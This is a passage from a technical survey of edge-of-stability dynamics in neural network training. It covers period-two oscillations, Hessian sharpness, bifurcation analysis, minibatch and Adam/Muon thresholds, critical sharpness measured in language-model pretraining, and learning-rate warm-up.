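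Farid looked for the alternation in a Transformer with a single block, two attention heads and a width of 32. The network learned to predict the next symbol in 64 short sequences generated by a random process with 12 symbols. Farid trained it at 56 learning rates from 0.02 to 4 and repeated the sweep with three random seeds. Training used full-batch gradient descent, so sampling noise could not cause irregular motion. The work is a single-author preprint, and an AI assistant helped write and run the code, so the results need independent replication.

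For each seed, 48 of the 56 runs trained without diverging. Farid took the last 400 losses of each run, removed the slow downward trend and computed the correlation between each fluctuation and the next. This lag-1 autocorrelation is −1 when the loss alternates perfectly.

| Learning rate | Median lag-1 autocorrelation, range over three seeds |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | −0.99 to −0.97 |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | −0.95 to −0.92 |
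| 0.3 to 1 | −0.74 to −0.68 |
| 1 and above | −0.66 to −0.32 |

None of the runs settled on a fixed point. At η = 0.137, the power spectrum of the fluctuations had a peak at frequency 1/2, or one cycle every two steps. It also had power in a band of low frequencies, because the size of the oscillation changed slowly.

The alternation lasted for hundreds of steps at many learning rates, which a quadratic loss would not allow, so higher-order terms must have limited it. But the size of the loss fluctuations does not measure how far the weights move, because the two points of an orbit in a symmetric valley have the same loss, and the alternation between them does not appear in it.

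At higher learning rates the motion became irregular, and then training diverged. In one seed every rate from 2.04 upwards diverged, while in the other two, successful rates alternated with divergent ones in the range from 1.5 to 2.5. This resembles the route from period two to chaos in the small models, but Farid does not claim a full period-doubling cascade, because 400 steps of a drifting loss are too few to resolve longer periods.

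The sharpness also gives a reason to doubt a period-doubling cascade. Across the whole range of learning rates at which training succeeded, the final sharpness was between 1.00 and 1.21 times the threshold. On the double well, the period-two orbit stays stable until the curvature at the minimum is about 1.24 times the threshold. The comparison is loose because Farid measured curvature at the moving weights, not at a minimum, but it suggests that the irregular motion has another source.

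### Several unstable directions

One candidate explanation is the number of directions involved. Farid continued 26 of the runs and computed the six largest eigenvalues of the Hessian at pairs of consecutive steps. Between two and six exceeded 2/η at any time, with a median of four, and the largest was 5% to 14% above the threshold. An earlier pass with power iteration had found an excess of only 2% to 7%, because the top eigenvectors at consecutive steps were nearly perpendicular and power iteration mixed them together. Other studies that used the method may have underestimated the excess too.

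The curvature along the actual step, however, equaled 2/η to within 0.2% in every run, in line with Litman's identity. Farid computed it from successive gradients g as

(gₜ − gₜ₊₁)·gₜ / (η‖gₜ‖²)

This expression equals 2/η when the next gradient's component along the current gradient is the exact reverse of the current gradient. This reversal corresponds to a multiplier of −1 measured along the weights' path. Any sustained alternation of constant size produces the same value, so observing it confirms the alternation but adds no independent evidence for a bifurcation.

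The two curvature measurements are compatible because a step combines many eigenvector directions. The top eigenvector accounted for 1% to 18% of a step's squared length. The curvature along the step is the average of all the eigenvalues, each weighted by its eigenvector's share of that squared length, so eigenvalues above the threshold can balance those below it.

Several unstable directions are a difficulty for the textbook theory. Gan summarizes the standard argument in the June 2026 preprint. If one multiplier is −1 and all the others are smaller than one in size, a curve called the center manifold passes through the fixed point and attracts nearby orbits. The motion along this curve then determines the stability of the whole system, however many weights it has. With four multipliers near −1, the center manifold is four-dimensional, and a single coefficient no longer determines the motion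 on it.

In training, two curvatures commonly sit at the threshold together, because self-stabilization holds the first eigenvalue near 2/η while the next one rises to the same value. When an outside parameter drives the instability, this happens only by coincidence. Litman's analysis covers minima where several directions share the largest curvature, and the central flow predicts the average size of the oscillation in each direction. Neither describes the individual oscillations, and Farid leaves open why they stay bounded.

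### The sign of the coefficient

Gan measured the sign of the first Lyapunov coefficient in a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, trained to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images using 5,000 examples. The learning rates η were 0.05 and 0.02, which put the threshold 2/η at 40 and 100, and the sharpness reached the threshold in both runs. Gan evaluated Mulayoff and Stich's criterion along the top eigenvector during training. The stabilizing side of the criterion exceeded the destabilizing side by a large margin while the sharpness oscillated around 2/η.

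A soft onset requires a positive value, and the result agrees with training having stayed stable. But the criterion holds at an isolated minimum, and the weights are not at one in the middle of training. The Hessian may have zero eigenvalues there, so Gan used a pseudoinverse, which skips them.

Nearly flat directions remain in the sum and can dominate it. At equal third derivatives, a direction with curvature 0.01 counts 10,000 times as much as one with curvature 100. The criterion also assumes that the weights have time to settle in each direction. At η = 0.05 and curvature 0.01, that takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) = 2,000 steps, and by then the network has changed. Any directions with negative curvature enter with the opposite sign. The measurement is therefore favorable evidence about the coefficient's sign in one network, but the coefficient's size means little.

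### A loss that is still falling

Bifurcation theory usually concerns fixed points and periodic orbits. At the edge of stability, the loss is still falling, so the gradient is not zero and the weights are not near a fixed point. Strictly speaking, there is no steady state there to lose stability.

The stability of a whole training run can be studied without assuming a steady state. In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) distinguish dynamical stability, which is whether a small disturbance to the weights of a fully trained network dies out, from orbital stability, which is whether a disturbed training run stays close to the undisturbed one.

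Danovski and colleagues studied a network with 83 parameters, 10 of its units in a single hidden layer, that learns to tell three species of iris from four measurements of the flower. They trained it by full-batch gradient descent, started copies from slightly different weights and followed the average distance d between the copies and the original. From it they computed

Λ = (1/τ) ln(d(τ)/d(0))

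where τ is the step at which the distance stops growing because it is as large as the region that the runs occupy. This is a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby runs separate. A positive value that persists indicates chaos. Depending on the learning rate, they found what they call hints of regular and of chaotic behavior. That supports the view of training as a dynamical system, but an exponent of either sign does not identify a flip.

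In Hofmann's chain of equal weights, the Lyapunov exponent marks the flip bifurcation. The multiplier of the minimum is exactly 1 − 2c at every depth, where c is the learning rate divided by its threshold value, so the exponent at the minimum is ln|1 − 2c|. It is −0.22 at c = 0.9 and zero at c = 1. Just past the threshold, the trajectory's exponent is negative again because the new period-two orbit attracts nearby trajectories. It becomes positive only when the motion is chaotic.

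This signature is harder to see in networks with more weights than data, because their flat directions have multipliers close to 1, which keeps the largest exponent near zero on both sides of the threshold. Farid found that small deviations in the Transformer were multiplied by between 0.9998 and 1.019 every two steps. Flat directions alone would give the lower figure. At the upper figure, a deviation doubles in about 74 steps, which is consistent with weak chaos but not with a strongly attracting period-two orbit.

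Farid also computed the multipliers of two successive steps at individual points on the path, and the largest were often a complex pair near +1. In the worked example of the self-stabilization cycle, the balance has such a pair, 0.99 ± 0.2i, which comes from the slow exchange between the oscillation and the sharpness. Farid may have measured the same exchange.

Another way to handle the missing steady state is averaging, in which the slowly moving center of the oscillation replaces the fixed point, as in the central flow. Farid cites a 2026 derivation by Berthier that obtains the same flow with the method of multiple scales, a standard tool of mechanics, using time scales of 1, 1/η and 1/η² steps. At η = 0.01 these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps.

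Such a separation works only if the oscillation settles before its surroundings change, and near the threshold it settles slowly. On the loss L₋, each step shrinks a deviation from the period-two orbit by 20% when η is 5% above the threshold, but by only 2% when η is 0.5% above it. Since a network's sharpness stays near the threshold, the amplitude of the oscillation and the sharpness change at comparable speeds. Averaging can remove the motion of the center, but an analysis must follow the amplitude and the sharpness together, as in the reduced map.

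### Sharpness as a moving parameter

The sharpness is part of the system's state, and the oscillation changes it, whereas the parameter of a textbook bifurcation is set from outside. Farid explains the peak at frequency 1/2 across a hundredfold range of learning rates by proposing that training keeps its own bifurcation parameter at the threshold. The learning rate is still set from outside, and when Cohen and colleagues cut it, the sharpness immediately began rising again. But raising the learning rate does not move the network steadily further past the threshold, because the sharpness falls to the new value of 2/η.

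Before the feedback acts, the oscillation is tiny and the sharpness rises almost as if it were controlled from outside. In the 1980s, Neishtadt showed that when a parameter controlled this way slowly crosses a stability threshold, the system can stay for a long time near the state that has become unstable. This happens because the deviation from that state shrank for many steps before the crossing and needs many steps to grow back.

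For plain gradient descent the delay is easy to calculate. Let R be the sharpness divided by the threshold, so that the multiplier is 1 − 2R and the logarithm of a deviation changes by ln|2R − 1| per step. If R rises slowly and steadily, the deviation regains its original size when

∫ ln|2R − 1| dR = 0

with the integral running from the value of R at the start to the value at the exit. A sweep that starts at R = 0.9 ends its quiet period at about 1.107. The speed of the sweep drops out, so to a first approximation the exit depends only on the starting point.

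Itin (2026), in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, tested this relation using momentum with β = 0.9. The network had two hidden layers of 128 tanh units and learned from 2,000 Fashion-MNIST images of clothing. Itin first trained it at R = 0.5 for 1,500 steps, then reset the learning rate at every step so that R rose approximately linearly, re-estimating the sharpness every five steps. A second copy of the network started 10⁻⁶ away along the top eigenvector and took the same steps.

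The distance between the copies shrank by up to eight orders of magnitude and then grew back. A linear recurrence with no fitted constants tracked this distance in 81 sweeps. Its largest relative error was 0.041% in the median run, and it predicted the correct exit step in every sweep. When R rose by 0.003 per step, a sweep starting at R = 0.1 exited at R = 1.115, and one starting at R = 0.9 exited at R = 1.020. The entry–exit relation for this optimizer gives 1.118 and 1.029.

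This is the most precise evidence that a multiplier passes through −1 in a network as linear theory predicts. The method compares two runs, so it needs no fixed point, but it tests only the linear part of the theory. The deviations were tiny, the network was already well trained, and Itin imposed the sweep by changing the learning rate. The analysis leaves out three runs, and errors were larger in the slowest sweeps. Itin used AI assistants for the programming, as Farid did, and also for the analysis.

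Noise shortens or removes the delay. When Itin added random noise of size 10⁻⁷ to each component of the gradient, sweeps that started at values up to R = 0.5 exited at 1.05 to 1.06. With noise of size 10⁻⁵, they exited as soon as R passed 1. The theorem also requires smoothness. If the equilibrium moves with the parameter, the delay generally persists only in analytic systems, whose functions equal their own power series. These include networks with tanh units but not ReLU networks.

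The evidence for the delay is weaker in ordinary training. The pause of about 215 steps before the loss spiked in the 2021 run fits the theory. Itin trained a ResNet on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images without imposing a sweep. The sharpness overshot the threshold and fell back within one or two hundred steps, too fast for a period-two orbit to form. The overshoot was larger where the sharpness had risen faster (a rank correlation of 0.82 over 15 runs), as the theory predicts. It was also larger than the reduced model predicts, for reasons Itin has not identified.

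### The size of the oscillation

The feedback on the sharpness changes the meaning of the square-root law. Suppose the valley also flattens a little away from its center, and add a cubic term to the first line of the reduced map:

x → −(1 + ηy)x + kx³

Here y is again the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, and a positive k means a soft onset. The weights alternate between x and −x when ηy = kx², so x = √(ηy/k). When y is held fixed, this is the usual square-root law.

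In a network that is still sharpening, the excess y is not fixed. The second line of the map settles only when x² = 2α/β, where α measures how fast the sharpness would rise without the oscillation and β measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. The amplitude therefore depends on the speed of sharpening, and y adjusts to match it. With the invented values used earlier (η = 0.01 and x² = 0.01) and k = 1, the sharpness settles at 201 instead of 200. Two networks with the same learning rate can therefore oscillate by very different amounts at almost the same sharpness.

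The network tests of the central flow are consistent with this reading, because the theory predicts the size of the oscillation from α and β without using fourth derivatives. Litman's two-layer linear network followed a square-root law, but its learning rate made even the flattest minima unstable, so the sharpness could not fall below the threshold.

Itin found the square-root law in a larger problem, a least-squares fit to 2,000 Fashion-MNIST images with 7,850 weights. The loss is exactly quadratic, so the sharpness is constant, which removes the feedback. The nonlinearity was in the optimizer, which damped large momentum. Plain momentum diverged in all 39 runs above the threshold, but with one of Itin's damping rules, all 39 runs settled on a period-two orbit. The length of the damped momentum on this orbit is proportional to √(μ − 1), where μ is the learning rate divided by its threshold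 value. The measured amplitudes matched the exact solution to about two parts in a billion. A clean flip bifurcation can therefore occur in thousands of dimensions when the curvature stays constant.

### Losses with kinks

Litman's bifurcation analysis requires a loss with four continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks unless the activation function is smoothed. Even the argument about average curvature requires two. Between kinks, the squared-error loss of a ReLU network is a polynomial in the weights, so the Hessian and the threshold 2/η make sense at almost every point. This may be why ReLU networks also train at the edge of stability, although some in Cohen and colleagues' experiments became unstable slightly before reaching the threshold.

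In the one-weight ReLU model of Ma and colleagues, the loss near the minimum is exactly quadratic, so its third and fourth derivatives vanish and the bifurcation coefficient is zero. But the curvature drops sharply at a kink further out, which keeps the oscillation bounded over a wide range of learning rates. The kink doesn't affect the derivatives at the minimum, so measuring the coefficient would reveal little about the stability of such a network.

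### Which parts carry over

Linear stability analysis correctly describes small deviations in trained networks wherever the loss is smooth. It gives the threshold and the multiplier of −1, and in Itin's sweeps it also gives the step at which a deviation has grown back. It applies even though training has no steady state, because it also covers deviations from a moving run.

In trained networks, the period-two orbit is a good approximation of the fast motion when one direction dominates and the sharpness changes slowly, and Gan's positive coefficient makes a bounded oscillation plausible. Itin describes training at the edge of stability as running near such an orbit. The almost perfect alternation in Farid's runs at small learning rates agrees with this, but in the runs whose Hessians Farid examined, several directions were unstable at once and the motion was neutral or weakly chaotic. The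 delay also holds only approximately, since it depends on low noise and slowly rising sharpness.

The bifurcation diagram with the learning rate on its horizontal axis assumes that the curvature stays fixed as the learning rate rises. In a network that is still learning, the curvature changes, so the diagram does not apply. Raising the learning rate therefore need not produce the square-root law or the cascade of period doublings, and the irregular motion that Farid saw at high rates remains unexplained.

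## Minibatch training and language-model pretraining

Language-model training combines minibatches with an adaptive optimizer and a learning rate that changes during the run. Each update depends on which examples the optimizer draws, so training applies a randomly chosen map at every step. A point is fixed under all of these maps only if every minibatch's gradient is zero there, which is unlikely, as is an exact period-two orbit. A stability threshold can still exist, because small deviations may grow or shrink on average.

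### Why the sharpness settles lower

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is minibatch training without momentum or rescaling. Under SGD the sharpness usually settles below 2/η. A case with two weights, x and y, and two training examples illustrates one reason. Suppose the examples have losses ½ax² and ½ay². The full loss is their average, ¼a(x² + y²), so the sharpness is a/2, and full-batch gradient descent is stable when a/2 is below 2/η.

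Suppose SGD uses one example per step. When it draws the first example, it multiplies x by 1 − ηa and leaves y unchanged. Repeated draws make x grow in magnitude if ηa exceeds 2, so SGD is stable only while the sharpness a/2 is below 1/η, half the full-batch threshold. The threshold is lower because each example's loss is curved only in a direction where the other's is flat. Averaging the two losses halves that curvature, while a single-example step uses the full curvature.

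Batch sharpness measures what such a step meets. For a minibatch with gradient g and Hessian H, the curvature along the gradient is

r = gᵀHg / ‖g‖²

and batch sharpness is the average of r over minibatches. In the example it equals a, so it reaches 2/η exactly when SGD becomes unstable. More generally, a step changes the loss of its own minibatch by about −η‖g‖²(1 − ηr/2). At r = 2/η, the step leaves that loss unchanged.

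Andreyev and Beneventano introduced batch sharpness in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024). They found that under plain SGD it stays around 2/η, while the sharpness of the full loss is lower. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), Cai, Huang and colleagues point out that most of these experiments used ResNets on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They also object that batch sharpness does not reduce to ordinary sharpness when the minibatch is the whole dataset. It becomes the curvature along the gradient, which was at 2/η in Farid's full-batch Transformer while the largest eigenvalue was 5% to 14% higher.

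### The stochastic sharpness gap

Batch sharpness locates the threshold but does not explain how far below it the full-batch sharpness settles. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived that distance by adding noise to the self-stabilization map of Damian and colleagues:

x → −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

y → y + η(α − βx²/2)

As before, x is the displacement along the sharpest direction and y is the sharpness minus 2/η. The new term ζ is the difference between the minibatch gradient and the full gradient along that direction. It has mean zero and variance V.

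For the sharpness to stay constant on average, the mean of x² must equal 2α/β, exactly as without noise. But each step now adds η²V to the mean of x². To keep that mean constant, the factor 1 + ηy must shrink the existing oscillation a little at every step, which requires a negative y. Solving for it gives

y ≈ −ηβV / (4α)

With the invented values used earlier (η = 0.01, α = 50, β = 10⁴) and V = 4, the sharpness settles about 2 below the threshold of 200. The noise maintains part of the oscillation, so the sharpness can settle below 2/η. The variance V is roughly inversely proportional to the minibatch size, so smaller minibatches give lower sharpness. Slower progressive sharpening, meaning a smaller α, also widens the gap between the sharpness and the threshold.

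Liao and colleagues tested the formula on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared-error loss and η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. Their network with two tanh layers settled at a sharpness of 207.8 under full-batch training, 207.4 with minibatches of 1,000 and 190.8 with minibatches of 50. The sharpness of a convolutional network fell much more, from about 202 to about 131 with minibatches of 50. In the tanh network, the gap between full-batch and minibatch sharpness was proportional to the minibatch size to the power −1.27, and the measured noise variance was proportional to the minibatch size to the power −1.21. The predicted exponent is −1 for both.

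These runs support the mechanism more than the exact formula. At a minibatch size of 1,000 the sharpness was still above 2/η, so Liao and colleagues measured each gap from the full-batch value instead of the threshold. The absolute size of the predicted gap depends heavily on how one estimates α, and they compared the measured gap with the product βV only after rescaling the two to agree at a minibatch size of 50. The theory carries over the assumption that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold, and it treats α and β as constant and x and y as nearly uncorrelated. Like the theorem of Damian and colleagues, the proof that SGD follows the noisy map covers only about one cycle, but the formula describes a long-run average.

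### One unstable minibatch

Stability on average can hide an unstable minibatch. The usual analysis replaces each minibatch's loss with its quadratic approximation and asks whether the mean squared distance from the minimum stays bounded. Mulayoff and Stich show that this can give the wrong answer for the true losses. In their example SGD picks at random between L₊ = ½x² + ¼x⁴, the loss with a hard onset, and ½ax², with a between 0 and 1. The quadratic analysis gives the threshold

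η = 2(1 + a) / (1 + a²)

which is 2.4 for a = 0.5. Yet the expected distance from the minimum grows without limit for every η above 2, the threshold of L₊ alone.

The growth comes from rare runs that draw L₊ many times in a row. In the earlier table for L₊ at η = 2.1, a weight that starts at 0.05 reaches about 26,600 after twenty steps. The chance of twenty such draws is about one in a million, so this path adds about 0.025 to the expected distance. One more draw takes the weight to about 4 × 10¹³ and adds about 19 million to the expected distance. Because the weight diverges faster than exponentially under L₊, the expected distance grows without bound for any fixed nonzero chance of drawing L₊ at each step.

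Their general theorem covers any minibatch on which gradient descent diverges this quickly. If gradient descent is instead linearly stable on every possible minibatch, SGD converges in expectation from some neighborhood of the minimum. Both results assume that the minimum minimizes every example's loss and that each of these losses has positive curvature in every direction there. Large networks do not meet the curvature condition, since a single example's loss is flat in most directions.

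Training can also diverge in expectation without usually diverging in practice. In the example with a = 0.5 and η = 2.1, drawing L₊ multiplies a small deviation by −1.1 and drawing the other loss multiplies it by −0.05, so nearly every run converges. A practitioner would see stable training and, very rarely, a sudden blow-up.

### Critical sharpness

Power iteration needs second derivatives. Fast attention code for language models often does not support them, and the iteration can take hundreds of steps. Most studies have therefore stayed near 10 million parameters. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, avoid second derivatives by evaluating the loss itself. Their procedure uses the direction of the update that the optimizer is about to make:

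1. Try a learning rate and compute the loss after a step of that size, without keeping the step.
2. Double or halve the rate until the loss switches between falling and rising, which brackets the critical rate.
3. Halve the bracket repeatedly until its ends agree to within one part in sixteen, and take the midpoint as η꜀, the critical learning rate.

Critical sharpness is 2/η꜀. The search usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss, with no gradients.

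On a quadratic loss with plain gradient descent, critical sharpness is the curvature along the step, the same weighted average of eigenvalues that Farid measured. It never exceeds the sharpness and can be far lower. The earlier two-weight example has curvatures 20 and 1 and η = 0.11, and starts at distance 1 in the shallow direction and 0.01 in the steep one. Critical sharpness is 1.7 at first, because the gradient points mostly along the shallow direction. After ten steps it is 18.9, just above the threshold of 18.2, because the gradient has turned towards the steep direction. The Hessian is constant throughout, so a rise in critical sharpness does not necessarily mean that the surface has become more sharply curved.

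Kalra and colleagues observed a version of this in small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. Under full-batch training, the sharpness rose steadily, while critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped to the threshold of 2/η. With smaller minibatches, the two rose together. Past the threshold, the sharpness oscillated above 2/η, while critical sharpness oscillated more closely around it.

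They then trained GPT-style Transformers on web text with AdamW, which is Adam with a weight decay applied directly to the weights. Weight decay of strength γ shifts the full-batch Adam threshold to

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

The learning rate rose during a short warm-up, stayed constant and then decayed. The preconditioned sharpness fell during warm-up, stayed at the threshold while the rate was constant and rose again as the rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same overall pattern but oscillated below the threshold during the constant phase.

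### A model with 7 billion parameters

Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness at saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an openly published language model. Its developers pretrained it on 4 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of web text, then trained it on 50 billion more from a curated mixture, a stage they call mid-training. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start of pretraining, then rose through the rest of pretraining and mid-training.

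This is the largest model in which anyone has reported progressive sharpening, but the finding does not establish that training was at the edge of stability. After a warm-up of 2,000 steps, the learning rate decreased for the rest of pretraining and fell to zero during mid-training, so the threshold rose from then on. Sharpness would therefore have risen whether the network was held at the threshold or was sharpening well below it. The comparison with the threshold comes from the smaller Transformers.

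The same search can use two losses to measure relative critical sharpness. The update direction comes from one loss, such as that on fine-tuning data, and the search finds the learning rate at which a step in that direction starts to raise the other, such as the pretraining loss. Starting from the pretrained OLMo-2 model, Kalra and colleagues took update directions from mixtures of pretraining text and mathematics. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative critical sharpness for pretraining text was about ten times that for the other tasks. It fell as they added pretraining text, and the curves for the different tasks crossed when pretraining text made up about 0.7 of the mixture. They used this crossing to choose mixtures that limit forgetting.

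Relative critical sharpness is not a stability threshold, because the update does not follow the gradient of the loss being measured. If the step raises that loss to first order, even a tiny learning rate increases it, so the critical learning rate is zero and the measure is infinite. A large value may therefore reflect a conflict between the gradient used for the update and the gradient of the measured loss, as well as curvature.

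### The edge of convexity

Critical sharpness is based on a single optimizer step. Cai and colleagues instead simulate many steps of the optimizer on a quadratic model of the loss and measure how far the actual learning rate is from the rate at which this simulation diverges. To do this for language models, they first had to address a separate failure of the quadratic model.

Along a direction with negative curvature −κ, gradient descent multiplies a deviation by 1 + ηκ at each step. The deviation therefore grows at any positive learning rate η, and a smaller rate only slows the growth. Cai and colleagues measured negative curvature with a ratio they call saddleness, the size of the most negative eigenvalue divided by the largest positive one. In their language models, saddleness was mostly below 0.1 after warm-up but rarely zero. They call this state, in which the loss surface is almost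 convex, the edge of convexity. The quadratic model still diverges there, although real training remains stable.

Momentum makes deviations grow quickly even along directions of slight negative curvature. With β₁ = 0.9 and the largest curvature at the full-batch Adam threshold, Adam's momentum recurrence multiplies a deviation by about 1.77 per step along a direction whose negative curvature is a tenth as large. The deviation grows more than 300-fold in ten steps, which would obscure the effect of the learning rate in any test.

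The most negative eigenvalue is harder to measure than the largest. A single minibatch gives an exaggerated value, and the corresponding eigenvectors from different minibatches are almost perpendicular, so they mostly reflect which examples were sampled. Cai and colleagues instead multiply a vector repeatedly by the Hessians of fresh minibatches, adding the same positive constant to the curvature in every direction. If the constant is too small to cancel the negative curvature, the vector grows until it passes a cutoff. They use bisection to find the smallest constant that prevents this growth.

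### Testing for the threshold in language models

With that constant, λₚ, the test for the edge of stability goes as follows:

1. Save the weights, the momentum and Adam's rescaling matrix P at a checkpoint, and keep P fixed.
2. Replace the loss of each minibatch with its quadratic approximation at the checkpoint, and add a penalty that raises every preconditioned curvature by λₚ.
3. Run the optimizer on this model for 25 or 50 steps at learning rates on both sides of the one used in training, with the same minibatches each time.
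4. Record the lowest rate at which the weights move further than a large cutoff, and divide it by the training rate to get a ratio q.

Training counts as being at the edge of stability if q is between 0.9 and 1.1. The underlying threshold is the highest learning rate at which the mean squared deviation stays bounded once directions of negative curvature are removed. This rate is 2/λ for full-batch gradient descent and 2/a in the example with two training examples, where batch sharpness gives the same value. The short run is enough because momentum amplifies the instability. At 10% above the full-batch threshold with β₁ = 0.9, each step multiplies the deviation by about −1.77, so it grows more than a millionfold in 25 steps.

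Cai and colleagues trained GPT-style models with 43 million to 787 million parameters using AdamW and tested over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs. For the three larger sizes, they tried eight peak learning rates from 0.0003125 to 0.04 and tested ten checkpoints per run from the constant-rate phase. The table divides the learning rates at the point where the results change.

| Parameters | Highest peak rate with q mostly near 1 | Checkpoints with q from 0.9 to 1.2, up to that rate | Checkpoints with q below 0.9, above that rate |
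|---|---|---|---|
| 104 million | 0.01 | 51 of 60 | 19 of 20 |
| 344 million | 0.005 | 43 of 50 | 26 of 30 |
| 787 million | 0.00125 | 29 of 30 | 44 of 50 |

For the smallest model in the table, the critical rate stayed close to the training rate over a 32-fold range of training rates, which is strong evidence that the optimizer sets the curvature, as in Cohen and colleagues' full-batch experiments. About 60% of the checkpoints in the third column were at the edge of stability by the stricter criterion of 0.9 to 1.1. Negative curvature was at least as common, and at the three lowest training rates, 79 of the 90 checkpoints met the criterion for the edge of convexity.

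At high learning rates, the critical rate fell far below the training rate and the final loss was worse. At a peak rate of 0.04, the critical rate averaged about a tenth of the training rate. But the best peak rate for the 787-million-parameter model was 0.0025, already in the range where most checkpoints had q below 0.9, so the threshold did not mark the best learning rate.

A small minibatch was one of two conditions that made the edge disappear. In the 43-million-parameter model, q stayed near 1 for most of training with minibatches of 512 or 1,024 sequences. With 256, no learning rate in the tested range made training diverge after step 3,600. The minibatch size at which the edge appeared varied across five text datasets and correlated strongly (0.95) with the largest minibatch size that still gave nearly the best final loss, although with five points this is only suggestive.

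The other was a large drop in the learning rate. With a peak rate of 0.002, cutting the rate to 60%, 45% or 30% took training off the edge, and no later checkpoint returned to it. After a cut to 70%, 26 of 36 later checkpoints were back at the edge when the peak rate was 0.008, but none were when it was 0.0005. Progressive sharpening evidently needs time and a high enough learning rate to reach the new threshold.

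The test has its own approximations. Adding λₚ raises the largest curvature as well as the negative ones. At a saddleness of 0.1, this lowers the estimated critical rate by about 9%, nearly as much as the tolerance in the criterion. Cai and colleagues prove their guarantees for an average over many simulated runs, while the experiments use one. They also removed rare tokens from the test data. Adam divides by recent gradient size, so the weights for a token that almost never appears get a very large effective step, and one occurrence of that token can dominate the largest eigenvalues. The results describe the network's curvature on text without rare tokens, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens instead of the usual 50,000 or so.

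### Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer for language models, takes the gradient of each weight matrix and sets its nonzero singular values to approximately one. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, so a Muon step has about the same size in every direction where the gradient's singular value is nonzero, however small the gradient becomes. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked which features of the edge survive this change. "Sublate", a term from Hegel, means to negate something while preserving its essential content.

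For gradient descent on a one-weight quadratic, three events coincide at ηλ = 2. A step leaves the loss unchanged, successive steps exactly reverse one another, and the multiplier is −1. Chen and colleagues measured separate counterparts for Muon:

- Loss balance compares an effective curvature along the update with the value at which the expected loss change is zero. That value is 2ρ/η, where ρ is the share of the possible first-order decrease that a minibatch's direction retains. For a full batch ρ is 1.
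- Update alignment is the cosine of the angle between successive updates. A cosine of −1 means that two steps return the weights to where they were, as in a period-two orbit.
- Generalized sharpness is the largest curvature over all updates of the size Muon can make, divided by the sum of the gradient's singular values. Its threshold is 2/η.

Loss balance does not determine the alignment, as a small example shows. Take the loss ½‖W − Y‖², where W is a matrix with three columns. One Muon step subtracts η from each singular value of the gradient, which reverses any direction whose singular value was below η. If the three singular values are all 0.8η, every direction reverses and the cosine between successive updates is −1. If they are 0.1η, 1.1η and 1.2η, only the first reverses and the cosine is 1/3. The singular values sum to 2.4η in both cases, so the effective curvature is the same, 1.25/η.

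Chen and colleagues trained a model with 130 million parameters at four peak learning rates, using Muon without momentum for the weight matrices and AdamW for the other weights. Effective curvature stayed near its balance value throughout, while generalized sharpness was much higher and approached 2/η only during the constant-rate phase. The plateau at the stability threshold therefore persists under Muon, but the updates no longer alternate in direction. Successive updates were nearly orthogonal, with a median cosine between −0.048 and −0.032. Runs with a billion parameters and minibatches of 128, 256 and 512 gave the same pattern, with somewhat more negative cosines for the largest minibatch. With momentum of 0.95, successive updates pointed in similar directions (median cosine 0.71), and the loss was still near balance.

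Much of the missing alternation is due to minibatch sampling. In a tiny Transformer, Chen and colleagues found that update directions from different minibatches at the same weights were nearly perpendicular, with slightly positive cosines. Successive updates during training had slightly negative cosines. Sampling noise therefore hides most of any reversal, but a weak tendency to reverse remains.

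Loss balance is weaker evidence of an instability than a sharpness plateau. The 130-million-parameter run took about 40,000 updates, so the loss could fall very little per update on average. When a step's first-order decrease is much larger than that, the curvature term must nearly cancel it. Chen and colleagues prove a related result, that effective curvature cannot stay a fixed distance below its balance value if the loss is bounded below and the gradient sizes add up to infinity. This result, like Litman's identity for gradient descent, assumes that the weights keep moving.

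In their most useful experiment, Chen and colleagues continued training the 130-million-parameter model from one checkpoint with the learning rate halved, unchanged or doubled. At the doubled rate, effective curvature was at first 88% above its balance value and the expected loss change was positive. After 1,000 updates, effective curvature was within 1% of balance, and this branch finished with the lowest validation loss. A 22-million-parameter model also did best at the doubled rate. The recovery resembles the return of sharpness to 2/η under gradient descent. The result also shows that a rate that raises the loss at first can still be the better choice. However, the generalized sharpness values are estimates, and they have not yet repeated the runs with independent random seeds.

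### Loss spikes and warm-up

Teams that train large models usually start with a low learning rate η and raise it over the first few hundred or few thousand steps. The stability threshold, 2/η, offers an explanation. Raising η slowly lowers the threshold until it meets the sharpness, and from then on each small oscillation reduces the sharpness a little. Starting at the full rate can put the threshold far below the sharpness, causing a large catapult or divergence in the first steps.

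In the catapult example with loss ½u²v², warm-up gives a smaller loss spike but a sharper minimum. Starting from u = 0.1 and v = 5 with a constant learning rate η of 0.1, the loss rises from 0.125 to about 8.1, and training ends at a curvature of about 12.7. If η instead rises evenly from 0.08 to 0.1 over 40 steps, the loss peaks at about 1.1 and the final curvature is about 19.3, just under the threshold of 20.

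In the experiments on real networks in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2021), warm-up let the optimizer move from regions of high curvature to flatter ones that tolerate a higher learning rate. It stabilized training as well as several normalization and initialization methods did. Kalra and colleagues' 2026 measurements extend this to AdamW, showing that the preconditioned sharpness fell during warm-up. They also describe earlier work by Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), who used the critical learning rate to choose where warm-up should start.

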